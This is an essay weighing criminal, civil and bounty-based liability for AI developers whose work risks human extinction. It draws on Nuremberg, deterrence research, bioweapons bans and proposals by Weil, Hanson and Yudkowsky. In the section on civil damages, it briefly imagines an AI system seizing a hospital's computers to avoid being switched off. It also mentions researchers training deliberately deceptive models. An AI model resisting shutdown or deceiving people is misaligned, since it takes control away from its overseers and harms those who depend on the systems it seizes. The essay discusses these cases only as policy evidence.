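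Thompson's argument shows that Nolan can be responsible for what he does, but not that he should have done something else. The British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined an unemployed chemist, George, who has small children and hates chemical weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job. If he refuses, it will hire a man who would pursue the research much more zealously. George would probably slow the work down by accepting. Williams thought that George could still have good reason to refuse, because what he does with his own life matters to him. But few people would want to punish George for accepting.

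George's case is strong because his replacement would be worse and he takes the job to slow the work down. If Nolan's replacement would be exactly as careless as he is, Nolan protects nobody by staying, and his excuse only explains why he might as well be the one who is paid. Häggström compares developers who reason like this to players who always cheat in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but all do worse if everyone cheats than if nobody does. He also thinks people who bring up China forget that its leaders are unlikely to be any keener than America's to destroy the world.

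A developer can deserve less punishment if he feared that someone worse would replace him, and in a clear enough case he could deserve none. But he should be able to point to something he did differently from the person he feared, and he should have sacrificed something to do it.

### Governments let them do it

Developers can also say that they worked in the open and governments let them continue. This excuse has some legal weight if officials did more than keep quiet. In 1961 police in Baton Rouge told civil rights protesters they could demonstrate across the street from a courthouse. Louisiana then convicted their leader, B. Elton Cox, of demonstrating near a courthouse. The US Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1965 because a state can't tell people where they may protest and then punish them for protesting there.

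Most governments have given AI companies less than that. Nobody in authority has assured them that a 10% risk of extinction is acceptable. A legislature may do nothing because it is divided or busy, or because companies have lobbied it. A company that had lobbied against a law would have little ground to complain that nobody had told it to stop.

The excuse does raise a doubt about who is entitled to punish. If a government bought AI for its army, gave companies land for data centres and urged them to beat China, it would look hypocritical if it then jailed their staff for recklessness. Its hypocrisy wouldn't make Nolan innocent. But if a trial is supposed to call someone to account on behalf of the community, it matters that the community's officials took part in the conduct being tried. An honest trial would have to let Nolan call them as witnesses, and some of them might deserve to be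 tried too.

### Is it worse to admit the risk?

Alma and Bruno run AI companies. They read the same research, train similar models and spend the same amount on safety. Alma tells journalists that there is a 20% chance AI will kill everyone. Bruno says nobody can know the probability and declines to guess. Alma has almost confessed to recklessness, while a prosecutor would struggle to prove that Bruno was aware of any risk.

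The critics use developers' honesty against them. Häggström relies on what Altman and Amodei have said to rule out ignorance, and Elmore says that the companies "have all been writing their own prosecution". It is fair to use these statements as evidence, but it would be strange if Alma deserved more punishment than Bruno because she had told the truth.

The size of a risk can mean several things. Lewis distinguishes an objective chance, what a very well-informed observer could reasonably believe, what someone with only the offender's information could reasonably believe, and what the offender actually believed. Alma took a 20% risk and Bruno took no particular risk if we go by what each actually believed. They took the same risk if we go by what someone with their information could reasonably believe, because they had the same information. This measure seems the right one for comparing them,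 because people shouldn't be able to shrink the risks they take by refusing to think about them.

Duff's account of indifference leads to the same result. If Bruno avoids making an estimate because he doesn't want to know the answer, he may care even less about other people's lives than Alma does. Similarly, a courier who suspects there are drugs in his suitcase and deliberately leaves it closed can't easily plead ignorance in court.

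Alma's honesty may even count in her favour. A surgeon who mentions a 20% risk of death behaves much better than one who hides it, because the patient can then refuse the operation. Alma's warning does less good, since none of us can refuse on our own, but it gives voters and lawmakers a chance to stop her. Without such statements, far fewer people would be discussing a ban.

But Alma's warning doesn't excuse what she does next. If a bus driver tells his passengers that the brakes are failing and then speeds up, the warning doesn't make his driving any better. Some people would say the warning makes Alma's conduct worse, because she understood what she was doing. Her conduct is worse than that of somebody who made an innocent mistake, but not worse than Bruno's.

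### How many people would be in the dock?

Even if some punishment is deserved, it isn't clear who deserves it. Thousands of people contribute to a large AI model, and it is hard to say who is responsible for what an organisation does when so many people are involved. Thompson calls this the problem of many hands. If we blame only individuals, we may punish people who couldn't have changed the outcome, but if we blame only the company, we treat a director who ignored warnings the same as a receptionist.

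Thompson thinks we can hold individuals responsible more often than people usually assume. He asks whether a person's acts or omissions helped to cause the outcome, and whether that person acted from ignorance or compulsion. Describing the outcome precisely also helps. Perhaps no single person caused the whole of an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, but we may be able to find the people who skipped the usual safety checks. An executive who never touched the rig may be one of the most important causes if he neglected his duty. He needn't have foreseen exactly what the drilling team would do, only that people under pressure to finish quickly tend to skip precautions.

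By these standards, chief executives are the most blameworthy. They set the deadlines, receive the safety reports and can stop a training run, and few can claim ignorance or coercion.

Researchers have less power, but they aren't helpless. Under the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, a superior's order did not free a defendant from responsibility, though it could reduce his punishment, and the judges asked whether "moral choice was in fact possible". A German soldier who refused an order might fear for his life, whereas an engineer who refuses to work on a model will probably find another well-paid job within weeks. A junior colleague whose visa depends on her employer risks more and deserves more understanding.

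The rule on superior orders would nevertheless do little to convict either of them, because it assumes that the order was criminal. Under the Rome Statute, a subordinate who is legally bound to obey can escape liability for some war crimes if he didn't know that the order was unlawful and it wasn't manifestly so. An instruction to train a bigger language model isn't unlawful in most places, let alone manifestly so, though the engineer who follows it may be morally at fault for taking part.

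Suppliers and investors are further from the decision. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from a firm that had supplied poison gas to Auschwitz. It convicted the owner and his deputy, who denied knowing that the SS was using the gas to kill people. It acquitted a technician after its legal adviser had asked whether he was in any position to influence or prevent the sales. Knowledge and power seem the right tests, though a firm that sells AI chips is very different from one that sells gas to murderers, because most of its chips do ordinary work and it has no buyer who intends to kill. It might deserve some blame if it supplied a company after learning that the company had switched off its safeguards. An investor with a seat on the board could be in a similar position, but a teacher whose pension fund holds a few of the company's shares could not.

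Governments have more power than any AI developer because they can ban the development of advanced AI. But nobody can imprison a state. Individual ministers will say they had one vote in a cabinet of 20, and voters can say they had one among millions.

In some disasters, there might be hardly anyone to punish. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a future in which everyone dies although nobody intends it. Businesses let AI handle their letters, people buy robots to do the laundry, and some countries give robots legal rights. Robots eventually do nearly all the work and most of the buying. Solar panels become more profitable than crops, so farmland disappears and most of the remaining humans starve. A prosecutor could blame both the firms that sold the robots and the millions of people who bought them.

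Thompson accepts that even after we have blamed everyone as much as they deserve, the total blame may still seem much too small for the harm. But he doesn't think that is a reason to stop looking for responsible individuals. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately avoided naming officials who had failed, and one of its chairmen later said that a list of "bad actors" would have blown the commission apart. Thompson objects that a report that doesn't name them gives later officials too little guidance.

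He would also choose people in advance to watch for faults in an organisation and get them fixed. These people would have to be independent and well informed, which is difficult because those who know a company best usually have friends there. An AI company could give one person the power to halt any training run and a duty to do so if certain tests failed. If she let the run continue after a failed test, we would know whom to blame, and she could hardly say that everyone had made the decision.

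### Punishing what was legal at the time

At the "Berkeley trials" that Elmore predicts after a warning shot, the defendants would say that they had broken no law, invoking the legal principle *nullum crimen sine lege* ("no crime without a law"). Elmore answers that the defendants at Nuremberg said the same and it didn't save them, even though nobody had ever been punished for trying to exterminate a whole race. Building killer machines like these is also unprecedented.

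The principle against retroactive punishment protects people from rulers who decide after the event whom to punish. It also lets people find out what the law forbids and plan their lives accordingly. The US Constitution bars both Congress and the states from passing retroactive criminal laws, so an American court couldn't hold the Berkeley trials under a new statute. The European Convention on Human Rights contains the same general rule, but it allows trials for acts that were already criminal under "the general principles of law recognised by civilised nations". An international tribunal might try to rely on a similar exception.

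The judges at Nuremberg met this objection most directly on the charge of waging aggressive war. They called the maxim against retroactive punishment a principle of justice, but thought it did not protect people who had invaded their neighbours in defiance of treaties, because "the attacker must know that he is doing wrong". Germany had signed a treaty in 1928 renouncing war as an instrument of national policy. However, no treaty said that individuals would go to prison for breaking it, so many lawyers still regard this part of the judgment as retroactive.

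The murders were an easier case. Killing prisoners and civilians was already a crime under the laws of war, and murder was a crime in Germany too. The term "crimes against humanity" and the court were both fairly new, but no defendant could have thought that decent people allowed mass murder. The judges were also more cautious than Elmore suggests. They declined to treat the prewar persecution of German Jews as a crime against humanity under their charter, because nobody had proved a sufficient link with the war.

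After the war, German courts faced similar problems with people who had used Nazi laws to get rid of their enemies. In 1944 a woman reported her husband for insulting Hitler while he was home on leave from the army. A military court sentenced him to death, but the army sent him back to the front instead. In 1949 a German court convicted her of unlawfully depriving him of his freedom.

Gustav Radbruch, a legal philosopher who had been Germany's justice minister in the 1920s, had argued in 1946 that judges should normally apply even unjust statutes, but not if the injustice was intolerable. On his view, a monstrous Nazi law could not protect an informer. The English philosopher H. L. A. Hart disagreed. Hart thought that an evil law was still a law, and that it was dishonest to pretend otherwise. The Germans could let the woman go free or pass an openly retroactive statute to punish her. Either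 choice would sacrifice something valuable, and Hart wanted them to admit it. (He relied on an inaccurate report that the court had declared the Nazi statute void.)

Radbruch's argument is of little use against AI developers. It removes the protection that an evil law gives someone against an ordinary criminal charge. German courts used it in the 1990s to convict border guards who had shot people trying to escape from East Germany. Killing had been a crime there too, but the guards relied on rules that allowed them to shoot. Nolan's defence is that no statute clearly forbids him to endanger humanity, and striking down an evil law wouldn't create that prohibition.

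Hart's approach would at least allow an honest debate. A parliament free to punish Nolan retroactively could declare that it was doing so because letting him go would be worse. It would then have to show that what he did was gravely wrong and that he must have known it was wrong at the time.

Elmore has a good reply about what Nolan knew. People have always thought it wrong to gamble with strangers' lives, and laws against reckless endangerment are much older than AI, so Nolan can't claim that the idea would surprise him.

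But people also accept that some risks are worth taking, and they disagree about which ones. The men who ran the death camps didn't need a forecast to know they were killing people. Nolan could only have known he was committing a crime if he knew that the danger was real, that his work increased it, and that no cure for cancer or ageing could make up for it. Informed and decent people still disagree about all of this. A judge who told him in 2030 that every civilised legal system had already condemned his training run would be wrong. The disaster would also make it harder for her to judge him fairly, because a risk that experts had disputed for years would now look obvious.

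The Nuremberg answer would work much better against someone who deliberately released a machine to kill everyone, since no legal order permits murder. It would hardly be needed against a company that lied to regulators about a failed safety test, because many countries already punish such lies.

If Congress passed a clear ban in 2027, a court could fairly jail Nolan for a training run in 2028 but not for an identical one in 2026. This may frustrate a retributivist, because Nolan was just as indifferent to other people's lives both times. But a person can deserve punishment that the state may not impose. If the state wanted to punish Nolan for the 2026 run, it should have told him beforehand that such a run was a crime.

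## Would the threat of prison prevent a catastrophe?

Telling Nolan in advance that his next training run is a crime may also persuade him not to start it. Criminologists call this effect deterrence. In the simplest model, the expected punishment is the length of the sentence multiplied by the chance of getting it. Sanders and Casar's bill would allow 20 years in prison, so if Nolan thinks he has a 5% chance of conviction, his expected sentence is one year. He might well accept that for a share in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

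In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. This suggests that a certain one-year sentence would deter people more than a 50% chance of a two-year sentence, though both come to one expected year in prison. When prosecutors in Richmond, Virginia, threatened felons with much longer sentences for gun crimes, researchers found no apparent effect. Teenagers in Florida committed almost as many crimes after turning 18, when they faced adult courts and heavier penalties, as before. Californians who risked 25 years or more for a third serious crime had arrest rates about 20% lower than a similar group who didn't, but preventing those crimes was probably worth far less than the prison places cost. By contrast, an experiment with people who hadn't paid their fines found that the threat of a short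 spell in jail was powerful when it was imminent and almost certain.

Nagin infers that making an already long sentence longer deters few people, if any. So Congress would probably deter Nolan more by raising his chance of getting caught from 5% to 10% than by raising the maximum sentence from 20 years to 40, though either change would double his expected punishment. People also lose friends, jobs and standing when they are arrested, whatever the court decides. Nolan's investors might abandon him long before a verdict.

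Most of this research concerns people who steal cars or carry guns, and the evidence on companies is less encouraging. Simpson and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, reviewed 106 studies and found that laws had a small deterrent effect on companies, with too little data to tell whether they deterred individuals. Punitive sanctions had no significant effect on companies in the ten studies that CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence* describes. Schell-Busey and colleagues (2016), in *What Works?*, found that regulatory policy, which includes inspections, was the only single measure that deterred companies, though not consistently. Combinations of measures deterred them more consistently. The threat of prison without inspections is therefore probably a weak deterrent for an AI company.

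### Punishment needs survivors

No one can be convicted after human extinction, so a longer prison sentence for causing it would not deter anyone. The law has to apply earlier, for instance when a company collects chips without a permit or starts a training run above the legal limit. The police must also be able to stop the work at once, because even a certain conviction would come too late if the trial takes two years and building the model takes six months.

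The threat of prison is also weakest against the people who most believe in superintelligence, because they expect either utopia or ruin. Suppose Nolan is sure that his machine will either kill everyone or cure ageing. If it kills everyone, he will not go to prison. If it cures ageing, he might live for another 1,400 years, on Bostrom's assumptions, so a 20-year sentence would take about 1.4% of his remaining life, and he may expect a grateful public to pardon him. An executive who thinks AI is just a profitable kind of software has much more to fear, because 20 years is half his career.

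Quick arrests would matter even to Nolan, who would hate to sit in a cell while his rival Vera finished her machine. He also can't build his own alone. He needs engineers, a bank, an electricity supplier and a chip supplier. Most of these people expect neither utopia nor ruin, so many would stop working with him as soon as it became illegal. This is probably the best reason to think a criminal ban could help, and it applies even if prison doesn't frighten Nolan.

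### How have other bans fared?

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and requires its members to ban such weapons at home. In Britain and the United States, a person who develops one can go to prison for life. But American law long allowed people to own plague bacteria. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with links to white supremacists, ordered some from a commercial supplier. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over how he had placed the order. Congress then required laboratories to register before sending or receiving dangerous germs, which made it much easier to catch someone before he had a weapon.

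The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme. Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian drug developer, employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed bad meat. Western governments understood the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The convention had no inspectors who could have uncovered it, and Soviet scientists didn't have to fear prison for taking part, because they worked for the state that would have prosecuted them.

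The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors and requires members to make the weapons a crime under their own laws. By 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, but Syria's government used sarin again after joining in 2013. Private groups have made chemical weapons too. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo underground and killed more than a dozen people. Japan passed a law against making sarin about a month later. It already had the death penalty for murder, but that hadn't deterred a group whose leader taught that the world was about to end.

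In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. China had rules against this but no law making it a specific crime, so a court convicted him of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant edited embryos, with a maximum sentence of seven years. The only other gene-edited baby known to have been born is a third child from He's experiment.

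The prison sentence may have contributed to that, but scientists around the world had condemned the experiment before He Jiankui was convicted, and few couples have a medical need for edited embryos. Prison also did not end his interest in the subject. After his release in 2022, he went back to research and proposed editing embryos to prevent Alzheimer's disease. American start-ups have since raised money for embryo editing, and at least one has reportedly considered working in a country with looser rules.

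These bans worked best when few people wanted the product and outsiders could check who was making it, and worst against governments that wanted it themselves. Advanced AI is much harder to ban in two of these respects, because companies expect to earn fortunes from it and armies want it.

### Could anyone hide a training run?

Enforcement would be easier for AI than for germs, which a trained person can grow in a small room. Training the largest models takes data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can see the buildings and their cooling equipment. Extinction Bounties describes the equipment and specialised staff such a project needs as reliable "heat signatures". Nvidia designs most of the chips for this training, one firm in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced ones, and one Dutch firm makes the machines that print their finest circuits. A government that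 tracked new chips would know where most large training runs could take place.

But chips already sold are scattered around the world and have many lawful uses. American prosecutors have charged several people with smuggling Nvidia chips to China, so investigators can trace some shipments, but presumably others get through. Weapons-grade uranium is rare and the plants that make it are hard to disguise, whereas a room of servers looks much the same whether it is used to predict the weather or to train a forbidden model. A company could also spread one training run over many sites, though this would make it slower.

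Better methods are a greater problem because they reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. If that amount halved every year, a model that once took 10<sup>25</sup> operations could be matched after five years with about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and would have more and smaller companies to watch each time. Finished models are even easier to hide, because a thief can carry one away on a few disks. Police could probably catch most of the largest training runs today, but they should expect this to get harder.

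### What could criminal law make worse?

If one country threatened developers with prison, some of them would leave. Extinction Bounties' *Making It Global* warns that other governments might welcome them for economic or strategic reasons, creating "safe havens" for dangerous work. Developers who stayed might hide their work. Outsiders know about the break-in at Hugging Face and the later incidents partly because OpenAI published reports on them, and a company would hardly publish such reports if training its models were a crime.

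Staff might also stop writing down their worries. If an engineer's email about a strange test result could help to convict her, her lawyer will tell her not to send it, and nobody will fix the problem. This is a more immediate danger than chief executives keeping quiet about how likely they think extinction is. American pilots who report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, unless the mistake was deliberate or criminal. They send in tens of thousands of reports a year. A similar rule for AI would be a partial solution. Lawmakers could protect people who promptly report a dangerous model and keep the heaviest sentences for those who conceal one.

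A vague ban would give prosecutors too much choice over whom to charge. If the law banned models that could deceive people, and every large company had one, the attorney general could charge any of those companies. A president might go after a firm whose owner had criticised him and spare one whose owner had funded his campaign. Even a fair prosecutor would struggle to explain why she had started with one company instead of another. A clear limit on computation would reduce this problem.

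A law that banned possessing deceptive AI systems could also make criminals of safety researchers, who are the people best placed to detect such systems. Some of them deliberately train models to deceive people, to find out whether further training can remove the deception. Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* argues that liability under hacking and copyright laws has discouraged outside researchers from studying social media, and that the stakes are even higher for AI. Lawmakers could exempt approved safety research, but then companies would have a reason to describe their ordinary work as safety research, and it's often hard to tell the two apart.

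### Could money do the job instead?

Governments could avoid several of these problems by licensing AI companies as they license drug makers and nuclear plants. An inspector who finds a fault can suspend a licence the same day, without proving guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Companies also have a reason to talk to inspectors, because they need approval for their next model. They may still influence inspectors by hiring their friends or wearing them down, and officials may approve something they don't understand. Licensing also needs a penalty for people who ignore it. A rich company could treat a fine as an ordinary expense, so prison could have a role as a backstop.

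The legal scholar Gabriel Weil would use civil courts. Nobody could sue after an extinction, so he proposes that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have been much worse. These damages would be for the larger disaster the company had risked, and the more closely the harm was connected to that disaster, the larger the award should be. A system that seized a hospital's computers to avoid being switched off would be much stronger evidence of extinction risk than a chatbot that gave bad tax advice. Weil doesn't think victims should have to prove malice or recklessness to get these damages.

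Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. The expected harm is 8,000 deaths, or $80 billion at $10 million per life, roughly the value American regulators use. If there is also a 10% chance that the model causes a smaller disaster that ends up in court, the punitive damages for that disaster should be $800 billion, so that the company expects to pay the full $80 billion. If the chance of extinction were 1%, the damages would have to be $8 quadrillion, far more than all the wealth in the world.

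No company could pay that, and once a company faces bankruptcy, larger damages no longer deter it. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation for the actual harm, although it has allowed courts to consider the harm that could have happened. There might also never be a near miss, if the first system able to do serious damage could also kill everyone. Weil's proposal would still give companies a reason to prevent smaller accidents, and many of the precautions against a catastrophe would also prevent those.

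Compulsory insurance could help when companies can't pay damages, because an insurer that has to pay them will want to know what its client is doing. Extinction Bounties' *The Forward* credits aviation insurers with helping to make flying safe by refusing to cover airlines that didn't meet strict maintenance and training standards. But an AI company's insurer would never have to pay for extinction, so it would have no financial reason to charge for that risk, or to spend money preventing it, unless it also had to pay for near misses.

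A company could instead compensate everyone in advance. If a life is valued at $10 million, the company would owe each person $100,000 for a 1% chance of death, or $800 trillion in total. A company that can't pay this would struggle to argue that its customers' subscriptions justify the risk, though it might reply that this calculation leaves out what everyone would gain from a cure for ageing.

### How would a bounty work?

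Extinction Bounties proposes that insurers pay before anything goes wrong. Its scheme is a narrow version of one the economist Robin Hanson proposed for criminal law in general in Overcoming Bias' *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*. Extinction Bounties' *The Hook* uses litter as an example. If dropping a sweet wrapper carries a $1,000 fine, all of which goes to whoever first reports it, people will buy cameras and watch the beaches. Insurers will then offer to cover the fine and charge careless customers more.

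For AI, the scheme would begin with a law setting an enormous fine for training a forbidden model. Suppose Nolan's company secretly starts training one. Ines, who plans the company's training runs, could copy the evidence, take it to court and collect the fine if the court convicts. Nolan can't rule this out even if his staff are loyal. If 300 people know about the run and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is a 95% chance that somebody will. His insurer would have to pay the fine, so it would want to inspect his computers before covering him, and his engineers might refuse to work without cover.

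Rewarding whistleblowers directly addresses Nagin's finding, because it raises the chance of getting caught. In American whistleblower programmes, large rewards have brought insiders forward. Extinction Bounties' *The Gist* cites Michael Bawduniak, who spent seven years documenting payments to doctors by his employer, the drugmaker Biogen, and received about $266 million when the company settled for $900 million. The American financial regulator has paid almost $2 billion to nearly 400 people since 2011. Spagnolo and Nyreröd, in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, call the evidence on such programmes "rather encouraging", including the evidence on deterrence.

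The fine is harder to get right. In Overcoming Bias' *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, Hanson would set it at the social harm divided by the chance of getting caught, plus the cost of enforcement. For the model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the fine would be at least $80 billion, which no engineer could pay. Extinction Bounties' *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?* accepts ordinary jail as a fallback. So the scheme would probably send uninsured people to prison after all, and Ines would get only what they owned.

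The informer might also prefer a bribe. Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* imagines a bounty hunter who could claim $10 million of a $50 million fine, and a laboratory that offers her $15 million to keep quiet. Paying her the whole fine would help, since the laboratory would have to match it and someone else could still inform. False accusations are another problem, even though hunters get paid only after a conviction. People who send tips to the financial regulator lose nothing if the tips are worthless, and *AI and the SEC Whistleblower Program* warns that AI could greatly increase the number of such tips.

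The scheme also has a loophole that matters more for AI than for drugs. Extinction Bounties says that offenders may report themselves, get their own fine back and become immune from other accusers. This helps break up drug gangs, because the members rush to confess. But Nolan could finish his forbidden model, report himself the same evening and lose almost nothing. To prevent this, the law would have to refuse him the reward and let the court seize the model.

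Extinction Bounties suggests leaving the exact definition of forbidden AI "a little fuzzy", apparently so that developers stay well away from the line, but it also acknowledges that huge fines for poorly defined violations could frighten people out of safety research. It would be hard to keep the definition vague without discouraging that research. The site's *Compare and Contrast* suggests a better arrangement, in which licensing sets the rules and bounties help to enforce them. Its *Next Steps* recommends testing the idea on less dangerous problems first, which seems wise because nobody has tried the whole system.

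### Would a worldwide ban do better?

Yudkowsky thinks that local or national measures can't prevent extinction. In his essay of April 2026, he argues that closing 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of the people. If one company shut down, others would hire its researchers and buy its chips. A superintelligence built in Iceland would be just as deadly to people in a city that had banned data centres.

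Yudkowsky therefore wants a treaty that would gather the specialised chips into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If a country built a secret data centre and diplomacy failed, the other powers should be willing to destroy it with conventional weapons. He says this openly because he thinks wars often start when one side fails to understand what the other will do. Most people can live with a law backed by force because they know how to avoid the force, for example by paying their taxes. In Nagin's terms, Yudkowsky is relying on certainty. If every government knew that a secret data centre would be attacked, an attack might never be necessary.

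Critics who share his fear of superintelligence reply that international law can't provide that certainty. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and still built nuclear weapons. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its soil in 1994 in return for assurances about its borders, but Russia invaded it anyway. The critics also think governments would be more tempted to cheat on AI, because a government might expect to win everything by building superintelligence first, whereas neither the United States nor the Soviet Union expected to win a nuclear war. If careful companies stopped while a dictatorship continued in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons, a treaty could leave us worse off than no treaty.

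Yudkowsky's defenders can fairly reply that North Korea took 21 years from joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to test a bomb, and that only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. An AI treaty that delayed superintelligence by 20 years would be very valuable if researchers used the time well. A government that believed superintelligence would kill its own people would also have no reason to cheat by building it first. But the treaty then depends on governments coming to share Yudkowsky's view of the danger, and most don't yet. Unless they do, a threat to bomb a nuclear-armed country's data centre would not be credible, and carrying it out could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty was meant to prevent.

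### When private people enforce the law

Yudkowsky wrote the essay after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. According to the criminal complaint, the suspect had written that if he was going to call on others to kill and commit crimes, he must lead by example. Yudkowsky condemns the attack and argues that such violence couldn't save anyone even in theory. If Altman died, OpenAI would appoint another chief executive and its rivals would continue their work. Attacks also turn the public against the people who want a ban. He thinks this is why some supporters of faster AI development have taunted their opponents for not being violent.

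Some readers were uneasy that Yudkowsky spent so long on whether violence works. A person who refrains from murder only because it wouldn't help might change his mind if he found a target who seemed irreplaceable. Yudkowsky denies that murder would be right if it worked. Killing a developer would also be wrong for other reasons. The developer may be mistaken about the risk rather than malicious, the attacker may be mistaken too, and the developer has a right to defend himself in court before anyone punishes him.

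The language of crime could still encourage people like the attacker. A bystander is allowed to shoot a gunman who is firing into a crowd. Someone who hears every day that Altman is committing the worst crime in history, and that the authorities refuse to stop him, may decide that he is in the bystander's position. He would be wrong, since killing Altman wouldn't end the danger and there is still time to change the law, but an angry young man may not see that. Legal private enforcement could also lead to abuse. *Fine-insured bounties as AI deterrent*, an early sketch of the bounty idea, says that large enough rewards could lead people to bring outsiders into a state that pays bounties in order to extort the money from them, which sounds very much like kidnapping.

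Yudkowsky replies that society can't stop discussing a danger just because a disturbed person might react badly, and that most people can tell a call for a law from a call for violence. He is right that this risk doesn't justify silence, but critics can still choose their words. A campaigner who wants prison sentences for training large models without a licence can say so, and explain why the licence matters, without calling anyone a mass murderer.
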